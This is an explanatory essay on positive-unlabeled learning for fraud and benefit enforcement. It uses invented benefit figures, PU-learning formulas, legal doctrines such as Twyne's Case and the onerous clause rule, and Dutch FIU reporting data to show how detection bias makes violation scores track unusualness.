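# When a classifier learns unusualness instead of a legal category

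## Confirmed violations and a mass of unexamined cases

A classifier built to find rule violations can end up ranking cases by how unusual they are, and a case can be unusual or illegal without being both. The classifier is at risk of this when its training data contain some proven violations, hardly any cases proven lawful, and a large number that nobody has examined. Benefit agencies, tax authorities, insurers and banks that look for money laundering all have such data. Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how to train classifiers on data like this. A "positive" is a member of the category the classifier should find, in this case a violation.

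### Features, scores and labels

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, which in enforcement are usually violation and lawful. It uses only features, the facts the agency has recorded and given it, such as a claimant's age, the number of people registered at the address or the date of the last change to the claim. Who sleeps at the address is not a feature unless someone has written it down. The classifier computes a score for each case, and the agency works down the list from the highest score until its investigators run out of time. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) describes this as common practice among insurers, who always investigate the claims with the highest predicted probability of fraud and never investigate those at the bottom.

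The classifier learns its scoring rule from past cases. In ordinary supervised learning, every past case is labeled with the right answer, and training adjusts the program until its scores separate the two categories as well as the features permit. A spam filter can learn this way because people can read a thousand messages and mark each one as spam or not. Enforcement records rarely include such a label for every case.

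### Why "no finding" does not mean "lawful"

An agency has to prove a violation before it can impose a penalty or demand its money back, so violations that come to light are documented. People can keep drawing a benefit without being formally cleared, and agencies have little reason to clear them. The records therefore contain confirmed cases, which an investigator, agency or court has found to be violations, and unlabeled cases, which have no finding either way.

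Bekker and Davis's survey *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2020) explains that an unlabeled case is either a negative or a positive that the labeling process missed. For a benefit agency, that process consists of the tip-offs, data matches, inspectors' hunches and hearings that turn a violation into a confirmed case. *PU classification under Non-SCAR* (2026) describes fraud detection the same way, with unlabeled data that include both legitimate transactions and undiscovered frauds.

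Cases that investigators opened and then closed without a finding come nearest to confirmed innocents, but they are a poor substitute. An investigation can miss a violation, and investigators picked those cases because something looked suspicious, so they do not resemble lawful cases in general. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, because an earlier decision determines which outcomes are observed. Medicine has an older name for a closely related problem, verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983. If doctors had a reason for giving only some patients the definitive test, estimates of a diagnostic method's accuracy can be wrong.

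*Tax Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Bourazas, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses Greek tax records to analyze 550 firms in a regulated part of the energy market that the tax authority had prioritized for inspection. Inspectors had found 37 of them non-compliant. The other 513 were labeled zero, either because they had not been inspected or because an inspection had found nothing. The model estimated that about five of the 513 were undetected violators, with an 80% interval from zero to eight. This estimate assumes that every violator was equally likely to escape detection, and it depends on the tax authority's own view of how often its detection succeeds. There is more direct evidence because the authority had already chosen to reinspect two of the six zero-labeled firms that the model ranked highest, and it had confirmed both as non-compliant. Two firms from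 the top of a ranking cannot establish a rate, but they do show that a firm labeled zero can be non-compliant.

Better evidence on the rate comes from outside law enforcement, where checking every unlabeled item is sometimes feasible. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, worked with a catalogue of proteins that carry signals across cell membranes. The catalogue listed no non-members, and a biologist asked for some could only answer "all other proteins". They drew 4,906 random records from a general protein database, excluding proteins already in the catalogue. A manual check found that 348 of these records, about 7%, belonged in the catalogue.

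The amount of undiscovered fraud involving public money may be very large, though nobody can count it directly. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, sorted fraud into three categories: adjudicated, detected but only potential, and undetected. Using data from 2018 to 2022, GAO's *Fraud Risk Management* (2024) estimated annual federal losses at between $233 billion and $521 billion. The range is wide partly because confirmed cases reveal so little about the rest. The White House budget office disputed the estimate.

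Some agencies look beyond their confirmed cases. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits to around 24.3 million people, checks a statistical sample of claims each year. The National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts 2025 26* (2026) explains that the department measures five or six benefits a year, carries forward old rates for others, and assumes a rate for any benefit it has never measured, usually borrowed from a similar one. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) reports the proportion of claims that the department overpaid or underpaid. Overpayments include honest mistakes, so even this figure is not the share of claimants who broke a rule. It is still far closer to that share than a count of confirmed cases would be, because claims are sampled whether or not anyone suspects them.

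### Notation

Six symbols describe the situation. They follow Bekker and Davis's survey, which builds on Elkan and Noto. Elkan and Noto were the first to represent labeling with its own variable, s. Pr(A | B) is the probability of A among cases where B holds.

- x is the features of a case.
- y is the truth about the case: y = 1 for a violation and y = 0 for lawful conduct.
- s is the state of the record: s = 1 for a confirmed case and s = 0 for an unlabeled one.
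- α = Pr(y = 1) is the prevalence, the share of all cases that are violations. Technical papers call it the class prior.
- e(x) = Pr(s = 1 | y = 1, x) is the detection probability, the chance that a violation with features x becomes a confirmed case. Technical papers call it the propensity score.
- c = Pr(s = 1 | y = 1) is the label frequency, the share of all violations that the agency has confirmed. It equals the average of e(x) over the violations.

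The agency sees x and s for every case. It sees y only where s = 1, because of the PU learning assumption that a confirmed case is always a real violation (Pr(s = 1 | y = 0, x) = 0). This is an idealization for enforcement, since agencies and courts sometimes find against people who did nothing wrong.

Two of the symbols are tied together. Every confirmed case is a violation, so the share of cases that the agency has confirmed is the share that are violations times the share of violations that come to light:

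Pr(s = 1) = α × c

Anyone with the file can calculate the share of confirmed violations, but that share doesn't show how common violations are or how often they are discovered. If 1% of cases are confirmed violations, violations may make up 5% of the population with one in five discovered, or 2% with one in two discovered. Bourazas and colleagues name this among the limits of their own study, because audit labels record how often inspectors detect fraud, which depends on both how often fraud occurs and how often audits catch it.

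How the detection probability e(x) varies across violations matters as much as its average. The "selected completely at random" (SCAR) assumption is that e(x) is the same for every violation. Elkan and Noto proved that, under SCAR, the violations can be ranked correctly from confirmed and unlabeled cases alone. The weaker "selected at random" (SAR) assumption allows e(x) to vary, but only with the recorded features. Despite its name, SAR is consistent with an agency catching nine in ten violations of one sort and one in a hundred of another, provided that the features capture the difference.

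### PU learning and its neighbors

Supervised learning uses labeled examples of violations and lawful cases to train a classifier to output Pr(y = 1 | x), the probability that a case with features x is a violation. PU learning aims to estimate the same probability without labeled examples of lawful cases. It infers what lawful cases look like by comparing the confirmed violations with the unlabeled mixture. This requires assumptions about how violations came to be confirmed, how violations differ from lawful cases, or both.

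One-class classification trains on the confirmed cases alone and outputs how closely a new case resembles them. If nearly all confirmed violators in a benefit file rent their homes, a one-class model treats renting as part of the violator profile, even if nearly all lawful claimants rent too. The model can't correct this mistake because its training data includes no lawful claimants. Bagirov, Ivanov and Shpilman (2022), in *Improving State-of-the-Art in One-Class Classification by Leveraging Unlabeled Data*, note that one-class methods guess what the missing category looks like, for example by assuming that its members are spread evenly over all possible feature values.

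More data does not always favor PU learning, however. Bagirov and colleagues built a small artificial example in which the negatives changed their features between training and use. The PU model, which had learned what the old negatives looked like, misclassified all of the new ones, while the one-class model was unaffected. The benefit of unlabeled cases depends on their being a fair picture of the population in which the agency will use the score. (Readers who turn to that paper should know that its α is the share of positives among unlabeled cases only.)

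Anomaly detection needs no confirmed violations at all. It outputs how improbable a case's features are under some standard of normality. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, define an anomaly formally as any x with

p⁺(x) ≤ τ

where p⁺ is the probability density of normal cases and τ is a threshold that the designer picks. The plus sign marks normal cases, the reverse of the usage in PU learning. A common anomaly score is the negative logarithm of the density, which rises as the features become rarer. In practice the designer seldom knows p⁺ and estimates it from unlabeled data, with whatever undetected anomalies those data contain.

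Unusualness, in the sense that matters for enforcement, is this same quantity, the rarity of a case's features in a stated reference population. The population has to be stated because a household that is rare among all benefit claimants may be ordinary among claimants in one city. The definition does not include y. Everyday vocabulary and some technical vocabulary obscure the difference between unusualness and y. Ruff and colleagues open their review with a list of words for an anomalous observation that includes "fraudulent" and "malicious" alongside "rare" and "atypical".

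All of these methods can produce a number for sorting cases, but an investigator cannot tell from the sorted list alone which quantity it is sorted by.

### An invented benefit

To illustrate the difference, suppose a country pays a benefit to single people, 100,000 people claim it, and claimants break the rules if they live with a partner they have not declared. The benefit and its figures are invented, but the NAO's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) lists failure to declare a live-in partner among the main reasons for overpayments of Universal Credit, Britain's principal working-age benefit, in 2024-25.

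The records show three groups of claimants: most live in ordinary households, some have finances that overlap with another adult's, and a few live in households whose recorded arrangements are rare among claimants.

| Household type | Claimants | Share of claimants | Violations | Violation rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 84,000 | 84% | 840 | 1% |
| Shared finances | 12,000 | 12% | 3,600 | 30% |
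| Unusual | 4,000 | 4% | 560 | 14% |
| All (invented figures) | 100,000 | 100% | 5,000 | 5% |

The prevalence α is 5%. Unusual households are the rarest group, at 4% of claimants, but the group with shared finances has the highest violation rate. Unusual households rank first when scored for unusualness and second when scored for violations.

Suppose the agency can carry out 4,000 investigations and that each one uncovers the truth. If it investigates the unusual households, it finds 560 violations and puts 3,440 lawful claimants under investigation. If it investigates 4,000 claimants with shared finances instead, it finds about 1,200 violations. Investigating 4,000 claimants chosen at random would find only about 200, so the score for unusualness does nearly three times as well as chance. An agency that compared its results only with chance would conclude that its classifier had learned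 to recognize undeclared partners.

The agency cannot make the better comparison from its own file because it doesn't have the information in the last two columns of the table. It knows how many claimants are in each group and which cases it has confirmed. If it has confirmed 1,000 violations, then c is 20%, and the 99,000 unlabeled claimants include 4,000 more violators whom the record does not distinguish from lawful claimants.

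The first question is what a score measures when the agency trains it on those 1,000 confirmed cases and the 99,000 others. It could measure the violation rate, the rarity of the household, the habits of the investigators who found the 1,000, or some blend of these. The second question is when the agency can recover the category at all. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. The violation rates in the table are not identifiable from the agency's file alone, so the second question becomes what else the agency would have to know or assume about how violations are found.

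## Legal categories and unusual conduct

In the invented benefit, claimants break the rules if they live with a partner and don't declare it, regardless of how many other claimants live the same way. Most legal categories work like this. A rule sets conditions, and a case belongs to the category if it meets them.

### The elements of an offence

Lawyers call the conditions that define a crime its elements. In *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, Hampton (2024) recalls serving on a London jury where the judge explained the elements of receiving stolen goods. To convict, the jurors had to be sure that the accused possessed the property, that it had previously been stolen, and that the accused knew this. If jurors doubt any one of these elements, they must acquit, however odd the rest of the story sounds.

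The crime of possessing stolen goods has different kinds of elements. Possessing the goods is conduct. The earlier theft is a circumstance, a fact about the world that the accused may have had no part in. Knowing that the goods were stolen is a state of mind. Other rules depend on a legal status, such as being married, owning a property or holding a license.

Money laundering resembles receiving stolen goods, but with the added element of purpose. The EU's 2018 directive on combating money laundering by criminal law requires member states to punish several forms of it. One is transferring property, knowing that it comes from criminal activity, in order to conceal its origin. Member states may also punish people who merely suspected the origin or ought to have known it. A bank's transaction records cover the elements of this offence very unevenly.

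| Element | Kind | What the transaction record contains |
|---|---|---|
| The person transferred property | Conduct | Amount, date and accounts |
| The property came from some earlier act | Circumstance | The account it arrived from, seldom the act itself |
| The earlier act was a crime | Legal status | Nothing |
| The person knew this | State of mind | Nothing direct |
| The person meant to hide the origin | State of mind | Nothing direct, though a roundabout route may be a hint |

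A Dutch case shows how much transaction records can leave out. In June 2025 the Amsterdam District Court convicted a man of embezzling €414,147 in healthcare funds and laundering €320,859. The money came from a healthcare company that his daughter managed. According to FIU-the Netherlands' *2025 Annual review*, the country's Financial Intelligence Unit (FIU), which collects reports of transactions from banks and other firms, had noticed large transfers from the company to the man's private accounts, cash withdrawals of thousands of euros a month, and heavy spending through TikTok. The same transfers could have been lawful if the company had owed him the money. Determining whether it did requires evidence about contracts, work done and what he knew, which a list of transfers doesn't contain.

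A classifier given only transaction data must infer the other elements of a violation from the conduct, which is one way its violation score can come to measure how unusual the conduct is.

Legal elements are not always precise. Hampton points out that legislators cannot foresee every circumstance and must update their rules for inventions such as the electric scooter. Two people who spend four nights a week together may or may not count as "living together" under the rules for a benefit. Officials and courts settle such cases by interpreting the rule. They may consider how couples ordinarily live, but an arrangement is not lawful just because it is common.

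Other elements distinguish between cases that hardly any other measure would separate. If a benefit excludes people with savings above €16,000, a claimant with €15,999 qualifies and one with €16,001 does not. The two amounts are about equally common, and the claimants are nearly identical in every recorded respect.

A confirmed case may also lack proof of some elements of the offence it is labelled with, because many confirmed cases never reach a court. A benefit agency can often decide that a claimant had an undeclared partner and demand the money back without proving dishonesty, which a fraud prosecutor would have to prove. If the agency's file records both these decisions and fraud convictions as s = 1, a classifier trained on it learns a broader category than fraud, even if every finding is correct.

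### Unusual compared with whom, and in what respect

Unusualness has no elements. It is a low frequency, and nobody can calculate it without first choosing a reference population and a set of features. For features with separate values, such as household type, the definition is

U(case) = −log Pr_R(F = f)

where R is the reference population, F is the set of chosen features, f is the values that this case has on them, and Pr_R(F = f) is the share of the population with the same values. U rises as that share falls. This is the usual anomaly score with the two choices written out.

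Whether a case is unusual depends on the population it is compared with. Suppose that 1,500 of the invented benefit's 4,000 claimants in unusual households live in one port city, where many people share large old houses, and that the city has 5,000 claimants in all. Claimants in such households then make up 30% of claimants in the city and 2.6% in the rest of the country. An analyst who compares the 1,500 with the whole country will flag them, but may not after comparing them only with their neighbors, even though the choice of comparison doesn't affect whether any of them has a partner.

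The choice of features matters just as much. Suppose a claimant lives in an ordinary household, is over 60 and changed her bank account last month. Her household type alone puts her in a group of 84,000, or 84% of claimants, but only 200 claimants, or 0.2%, share all three features.

Adding a feature can never make a combination more common, so a long list of features gives almost everyone a rare combination. Twenty independent yes-or-no features, each split evenly, produce 1,048,576 equally likely combinations. Among 100,000 claimants, about nine in ten would have a combination that no other claimant shares. To get a useful ranking, the designer must also choose how to group similar cases. For amounts such as income, designers use a probability density instead of a share, and the ranking can then depend on the scale. One income may have a lower density than another in euros but a higher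 density in logarithms of euros.

An instruction to look for "unusual" households, a term Danish benefit authorities have used, does not specify what to compare the households with or which facts about them to count. If nobody makes these choices, the software's default settings will determine them.

### Rare cases and poor examples

"Atypical" can mean that a case is rare in the population or that it is a poor example of its category, and the two meanings are easy to confuse. A penguin is a poor example of a bird, even in a colony where nearly every bird is a penguin. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, separates typicality from degree of membership using the example that robins and penguins are both fully birds, although robins are more typical.

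People grade examples even when a category has a strict definition. In *What some concepts might not be*, Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) asked participants to rate how good an example each item was of its category. Some categories had strict definitions (odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure), and others were everyday categories from earlier research (sport, vehicle, fruit and vegetable). Participants gave graded ratings in both sets, rating some odd numbers as better examples than others. In a second experiment, participants were also faster to confirm that the better examples belonged to their category. Psychologists had once taken graded ratings as a sign that the category itself had no strict definition.

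The third experiment ruled out the explanation that participants thought a number could be more or less odd. Armstrong and her colleagues asked new participants whether membership in each category was a matter of degree, then had them do the rating task. Laurence and Margolis (1999) report in *Concepts and Cognitive Science* that the participants all said a number is either even or not, but still tended to rate 8 as a better even number than 34. Laurence and Margolis conclude that people can have a prototype, a mental picture of the standard case, without believing that membership is graded.

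The prototype can nevertheless interfere with people's use of the definition. According to *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (2013), some educated adults classify 798 as an odd number, and many don't accept scalene triangles, whose sides all differ in length, as triangles. They make these mistakes even without time pressure and when they can state the full definition. The experiments tested numbers and shapes, not fraud investigations, but they make it plausible that a fraud investigator who knows the elements by heart could still miss a violation that doesn't look like one.

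Hampton doubts that typicality and membership come from separate mental processes. In his threshold model, people judge how similar an item is to the prototype and base both decisions on that judgment. The typicality rating keeps rising with similarity, while the probability of judging the item a member stays near zero at first, rises through a borderline region and levels off at one. The model is a good fit for ratings and yes-or-no judgments of 482 items in 17 categories. People may well sort fruit from vegetables this way. But a court that applied a legal category this way would be making an error, because it has to check the elements even when a case closely resembles the standard violation.

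The table gives numbers for both meanings of "atypical" in the invented benefit example, using the same 5,000 violators and 95,000 lawful claimants as before.

| Household type | Share of all claimants | Share of violators | Share of lawful claimants | Violation rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 84% | 16.8% | 87.5% | 1% |
| Shared finances | 12% | 72% | 8.8% | 30% |
| Unusual (invented figures) | 4% | 11.2% | 3.6% | 14% |

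A household type's share of all claimants measures how rare it is. Its share of violators roughly indicates how good an example of a violation it is, though psychologists would measure that by asking people. A household with shared finances is fairly uncommon among claimants but is the standard example of a violation, while an unusual household is both rare among claimants and a poor example of a violation.

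Neither number is the violation rate, but Bayes' rule connects all three:

Pr(y = 1 | x) = α × Pr(x | y = 1) / Pr(x)

For unusual households this gives 0.05 × 0.112 / 0.04, or 14%. A rarity score uses only the denominator, Pr(x), while a score for resemblance to known violators uses only Pr(x | y = 1). The resemblance score would rank ordinary households (16.8%) above unusual ones (11.2%), although ordinary households have one-fourteenth the violation rate.

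Machine-learning researchers have more than one definition too. Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, define the atypicality of an input as

−max_y log Pr(x | y)

which is high only if the features are rare in every category. Unusual households score highest on this measure, because they are scarce among violators and lawful claimants alike. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also define the atypicality of a whole category as −log Pr(y), and by that definition every violation in the invented benefit is atypical, including the 840 in ordinary households, because only 5% of claimants are violators.

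In experiments with several image and text classifiers, predictions for atypical inputs were less accurate and more overconfident than predictions for typical ones. This is a practical reason to keep track of rarity, since a high score for a rare household deserves more doubt than the same score for a common one. However, these classifiers were trained on labeled examples of every category, which a benefit agency does not have.

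### Four kinds of case

Rarity and unlawfulness can combine in four ways. If "rare" means living in an unusual household and "common" means living in either of the other types, the invented claimants divide as follows.

| | Unlawful | Lawful |
|---|---:|---:|
| Common household type | 4,440 | 91,560 |
| Rare household type (invented figures) | 560 | 3,440 |

A score for unusualness and a score for violations both rank most common, lawful cases near the bottom. Both scores can also rank rare, unlawful cases near the top. The man in Amsterdam may be an example, if few people with accounts like his receive large sums from a relative's healthcare company and withdraw thousands in cash every month.

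The scores differ for conduct that is common but unlawful. On some roads, for example, most drivers speed, so a search for outliers would wrongly flag those who keep to the limit. In the invented benefit example, 89% of violators live in common types of household, so an agency that investigated only the unusual households would miss all of these violators.

Rare conduct can also be lawful, as it is for 86% of the unusual households. Real payment data contain such cases too. FIU-the Netherlands' *Annual review 2024* warns about third-party payments, in which a supplier delivers goods to one customer and somebody else pays. Criminals use them to hide who the real customer is or where the money came from. But a customer in a country without a working banking system may have to pay this way, and the payment record may look much the same.

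### Unusualness as evidence

Courts have long treated odd features of a transaction as evidence of fraud. The classic English authority is Twyne's Case, usually dated to 1601. A debtor named Pierce owed money to Twyne and to others. He secretly signed a deed giving Twyne everything he owned, but kept using the goods, selling some and marking the sheep as his own. The deed became known only when the under-sheriff came to collect for another creditor and a crowd fought him off in Twyne's name. An Elizabethan statute made gifts ineffective if their purpose was to defraud creditors, so the court had to decide what Pierce had intended.

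Two reports of the case disagree about the evidence. Hawarde, in *STAC 5/A23/21r* (the title is an archive reference), dates the hearing to April 28, 1602 and lists seven "badges" of fraud:

- The gift covered all of Pierce's goods, down to "the shirte from the backe".
- He intended to defraud his other creditors.
- The deed carried a false, earlier date.
- It was a deed poll, a document made by one party alone.
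- Pierce kept the deed himself.
- He went on using and selling the goods.
- He kept the gift secret until the sheriff came.

Unusual clauses are not on this list, but they appear in the better-known report by Edward Coke, who prosecuted the case as Attorney General. The last of Coke's six marks of fraud is that the deed contained a declaration that it was honest, true and made in good faith. He adds a Latin maxim to the effect that unusual clauses always arouse suspicion.

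Hawarde's second badge is really the element that the others help to prove. The remaining badges are persuasive because an honest giver has little reason to behave that way, and a debtor who wants to keep his sheep has every reason to. This is a comparison of two frequencies, and statisticians express it as a likelihood ratio:

Pr(x | y = 1) / Pr(x | y = 0)

A feature is evidence of a violation if the ratio is above one, and the higher the ratio, the stronger the evidence. A rare feature is not necessarily evidence, because it can be equally rare among violators and lawful people. In the invented benefit, the ratio is 3.1 for an unusual household and 8.1 for shared finances, so shared finances are much stronger evidence even though they are more common.

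The judges also had facts that a classifier would usually lack. The scrivener who drew up the deed testified that its purpose was to defraud the other creditors, and according to Hawarde, Twyne in effect admitted it. Twyne was nonetheless a real creditor, owed £1,100. The court fined him and Pierce £200 each for the fraud and the riot together.

### Unusual transactions in Dutch law

In the Netherlands, banks, accountants, casinos, crypto exchanges and other firms have a legal duty to report "unusual" transactions to the Financial Intelligence Unit (FIU). FIU analysts examine the reports and declare some of the transactions "suspicious", which makes them available to the police and other investigative services.

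| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unusual transactions reported | almost 3.5 million | over 3 million |
| Transactions declared suspicious | 118,408 | 92,043 |
| Case files containing them | 16,306 | 15,068 |

In both years the number declared suspicious was about 3% of the number reported as unusual. This is not an exact conversion rate, because a report can sit in the database before an analyst makes use of it. (The English text of the 2025 review calls the 3 million reports "suspicious" in one place, although they are the unusual ones.)

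"Unusual" is partly a legal term here and only loosely a statistical one, since firms don't have to calculate how rare a transaction is before reporting it. Firms must report transactions that pass certain fixed thresholds, known as objective indicators. For example, every credit card payment above €15,000 must be reported, even if the customer makes one each month. These thresholds accounted for 60% of the reports in 2025. The other 40% were made under the subjective indicator, which means the firm suspected money laundering, an underlying crime or terrorist financing.

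A change in the rules can change whether a transaction counts as unusual. Crypto firms used to report every transaction of €15,000 or more, until new European rules removed that threshold. Their reports fell from 578,312 in 2024 to 327,826 in 2025, partly for this reason and partly because many firms based abroad no longer have to report in the Netherlands. Credit card companies filed 10,771 reports in 2023 and more than 420,000 in 2024, after the Dutch central bank told them to report all fraud, including past cases. One money transfer company added two countries to its high-risk list and had to report every transaction connected with them, including past ones. A classifier trained to predict which transactions firms report would learn a good deal about such instructions.

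Reports based on suspicion made up 40% of the reports in 2025 but between 81% and 90% of the transactions declared suspicious, depending on how the case file came about. On these figures, a transaction that a firm reported out of suspicion was roughly ten times as likely to be declared suspicious as one reported only because it crossed a threshold. Some of this difference may reflect convenience, because firms explain their suspicions in writing, which gives an analyst somewhere to start, whereas a threshold report usually comes with little context.

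Even a "suspicious" transaction is far from a confirmed violation. The FIU applies the label, without a court, when its analysis finds clear links to crime or enough to interest investigators. In 2025, 47,047 of the 92,043 suspicious transactions involved people whom investigators had already registered as suspects. FIU-the Netherlands also attributes part of the fall in the number of its case files to the departure of experienced investigators. Payment companies' reports led to fewer suspicious transactions because fewer of the reports concerned the Netherlands. If a bank treated the FIU's decisions as confirmed cases, its classifier would partly learn whom investigators already suspected, which transactions concerned the Netherlands and how many staff the FIU had.

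An EU regulation adopted in 2024 will change the Dutch reporting duty from July 2027 by making suspicion the general trigger. Firms will have to report when they know, suspect or have reasonable grounds to suspect that funds or activities are the proceeds of crime or connected with terrorist financing, whatever the amount. The regulation keeps fixed thresholds for a few cases, such as sales of very expensive cars, boats and aircraft.

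### Unusual terms in English contracts

English contract law goes further and makes unusualness part of a rule. In the Court of Appeal's *MS Amlin v. King Trader Ltd* (2025), Sir Geoffrey Vos restated what he called the onerous clause doctrine. It protects a party from a term in the other side's standard conditions if

- the term is particularly onerous or unusual,
- the party did not actually know of it, and
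- the other side did not fairly and reasonably bring it to the party's attention.

These are elements like those of an offence, and "unusual" is one way of satisfying the first.

The case began when a chartered ship, the Solomon Trader, ran aground in the Solomon Islands in 2019. The charterer went into liquidation in 2021, and in 2023 the shipowner and its insurer won an arbitration award that the charterer could not pay. With interest and costs, the award now exceeds $47 million. The shipowner and its insurer then sought payment from the charterer's liability insurer, whose policy contained a "pay first" clause, under which it would reimburse the charterer only for sums the charterer had already paid. The insolvent charterer could not pay first, so its liability insurer owed nothing. The shipowner and its insurer argued that the clause was onerous or unusual and was buried among the general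 conditions.

They lost. The judges held that the clause was not unusual, because marine insurers commonly use it. They judged it against practice in that trade, and the same words might well be unusual in a dentist's policy. Parliament had disabled such clauses against third parties in other kinds of liability insurance, but in marine policies only for claims over death and personal injury.

The insurer tried to introduce a large collection of other marine policies, some with the clause and some without. Vos refused to admit it because the insurer could have produced it at trial. He added that precisely how common the clause is "does not matter". He relied on earlier cases, a Law Commission report and the statute to establish that the clause was familiar in the trade. He also set a high threshold for "unusual", particularly between commercial parties.

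Vos accepted that a usual clause can still be onerous, though he thought this less likely when both sides are businesses. The doctrine concerns notice, and a business is likely to expect terms that it meets all the time. In this case, the charterer also had a professional broker, who ought to have pointed the clause out.

Two disputes over online games, compared in Devenney's *Spinning the Wheel*, suggest that judges look at what a clause does as well as how familiar it is. In Parker-Grennan v Camelot (2024), a coding error made a player think she had won £1 million when her prize was £10. The Court of Appeal held that the operator's terms were neither onerous nor unusual, because they only explained how to win. In Durber v PPB Entertainment (2025), another player thought she had won £1,097,132, and the operator relied on a term letting it cancel plays affected by a computer error. The judge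 found this term both onerous and unusual, and distinguished the earlier case because this term excluded the operator's liability. Devenney concludes that it can still be difficult to predict how courts will apply the doctrine.

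## How a score for violations comes to measure unusualness

The simplest way to train a classifier on an agency's file is to treat every unlabeled case as lawful. Everyone involved may know this is false, but it gives each case one of two labels, so standard supervised methods will run. Bekker and Davis note that people often do it for that reason. The resulting score has an exact formula that includes both the violation rate and the agency's detection habits.

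### The formula for the score

Suppose n claimants have identical features and k of them are confirmed cases. The classifier has to give all n the same score, g. The usual measure of its error on them, called log loss, is

−k log g − (n − k) log(1 − g)

and this is smallest when g = k/n. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the score is therefore the share of confirmed cases among all cases with features x, or Pr(s = 1 | x). A case joins the confirmed ones only if it is a violation and the violation comes to light, so

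Pr(s = 1 | x) = e(x) × Pr(y = 1 | x)

The second factor is the violation rate, which the agency wants. The first is the detection probability. The classifier learns their product.

Under SCAR, e(x) is the constant c, so the formula becomes c × Pr(y = 1 | x). Multiplying every violation rate by the same positive number does not change their order, which gives Elkan and Noto's ranking result. Dividing each score by c recovers the violation rates.

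In the invented benefit, suppose the agency has confirmed 5% of the violations in every type of household, or 250 in all.

| Household type | Claimants | Violations | Confirmed | Score | Score ÷ 5% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 84,000 | 840 | 42 | 0.0005 | 1% |
| Shared finances | 12,000 | 3,600 | 180 | 0.015 | 30% |
| Unusual (invented figures) | 4,000 | 560 | 28 | 0.007 | 14% |

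Claimants with shared finances correctly rank first. The scores are tiny because most violations are still undiscovered, so 0.015 is the chance that such a claimant is a confirmed violator, which is lower than the chance that she is a violator. But an agency that only needs to know whom to investigate first can use these scores without correcting the false labels.

### When investigators notice the odd cases

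Now suppose that unusual living arrangements catch investigators' attention. Investigators confirm 25% of the violations in unusual households and 2.5% of those in the other two groups. The claimants and their conduct are the same as before.

| Household type | Violation rate | Detection probability | Confirmed | Score | Score ÷ c |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 1% | 2.5% | 21 | 0.00025 | 0.5% |
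| Shared finances | 30% | 2.5% | 90 | 0.0075 | 15% |
| Unusual (invented figures) | 14% | 25% | 140 | 0.035 | 70% |

Unusual households now rank first, with a score almost five times that of shared finances. The top 4,000 claimants therefore include only 560 violators instead of about 1,200, and 140 of those 560 were already known.

A detection gap much smaller than tenfold can also reverse the order. The violation rate for households with shared finances is 30/14, or about 2.1, times the rate for unusual households, so the order reverses once investigators are more than about 2.1 times as likely to detect a violation in an unusual household. Detection could also be biased toward something other than unusualness. If inspectors mostly visited claimants near their own offices, the same formula would produce a score that partly measured distance from an office.

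The total number of confirmed cases is 251 instead of 250, a difference too small to alert anyone. But the mix of cases has changed a great deal, with unusual households making up 56% of confirmed cases although they are 11% of violators.

Dividing by c, which is still about 5%, no longer helps. The last column of the table shows the estimates an agency would get if it wrongly assumed SCAR. It would conclude that 70% of unusual households break the rules, when 14% do. The estimates still add up to 5,000 violators, so comparing them with a reliable figure for overall prevalence would not expose the mistake.

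*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) tested methods that assume SCAR on data where it is false. The researchers took eight fully labeled datasets, including census records, mushrooms and newsgroup posts, added artificial features, and hid some or most of the positive labels according to those features. A positive's chance of keeping its label ranged from 20% to 80%. The SCAR methods sometimes did worse than treating every unlabeled case as negative. Bekker and colleagues explain that these methods try to classify the right proportion of cases as positive. If they take that proportion from the wrong region of the data, they raise false alarms as well as missing positives, whereas the cruder method mainly misses positives. An agency that flagged 5,000 claimants from the table above would make this mistake, because it would flag all 4,000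 unusual households before any others.

*Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) notes that most research on PU learning makes this assumption, and *PUe* (2026) notes that real labeled sets often violate it. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) assigns every fraudulent case the same probability of escaping detection. *MINT* (2026), a system for finding illicit accounts in payment networks, counts each unlabeled account as illicit with a small weight π and as legitimate with weight 1 − π. Both methods raise the estimates for unlabeled cases, but because each applies one number to all of them, neither can correct for detection probabilities that differ between kinds of case.

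### When the likeliest violations are the easiest to find

A varying detection probability does not always spoil the ranking. He, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Instance-Dependent PU Learning by Bayesian Optimal Relabeling*, proposed what researchers now call the probabilistic-gap assumption. The gap is

Δ(x) = Pr(y = 1 | x) − Pr(y = 0 | x)

and it is large when cases with features x are nearly all positive. The assumption is that e(x) rises with Δ(x), so that positives which resemble negatives are the hardest to find. Bekker and Davis give the example of diseases with few symptoms, which doctors diagnose less often.

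Their proof that the ranking survives is short. If one calculates the gap from the labels in the file instead of the truth, the result is

Pr(s = 1 | x) − Pr(s = 0 | x) = e(x) × (Δ(x) + 1) − 1

A case with a larger true gap has a larger Δ(x) + 1 and, by assumption, a larger e(x). Both factors raise the score, so the order of cases stays the same, but the probabilities change. With detection probabilities of 2%, 4% and 6% for ordinary, unusual and shared-finance households, the scores are 0.0002, 0.0056 and 0.018. Shared-finance households still score highest, but their score is now 3.2 times that of unusual households, up from 2.1 times.

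In the invented benefit the gaps are −0.98 for ordinary households, −0.72 for unusual ones and −0.40 for shared finances. Investigators drawn to oddness break the assumption because they are best at finding violations in the middle group. (He and colleagues' original version would not apply here anyway. It treats a case as positive only when the gap is above zero, and no type of household has a violation rate above one half.)

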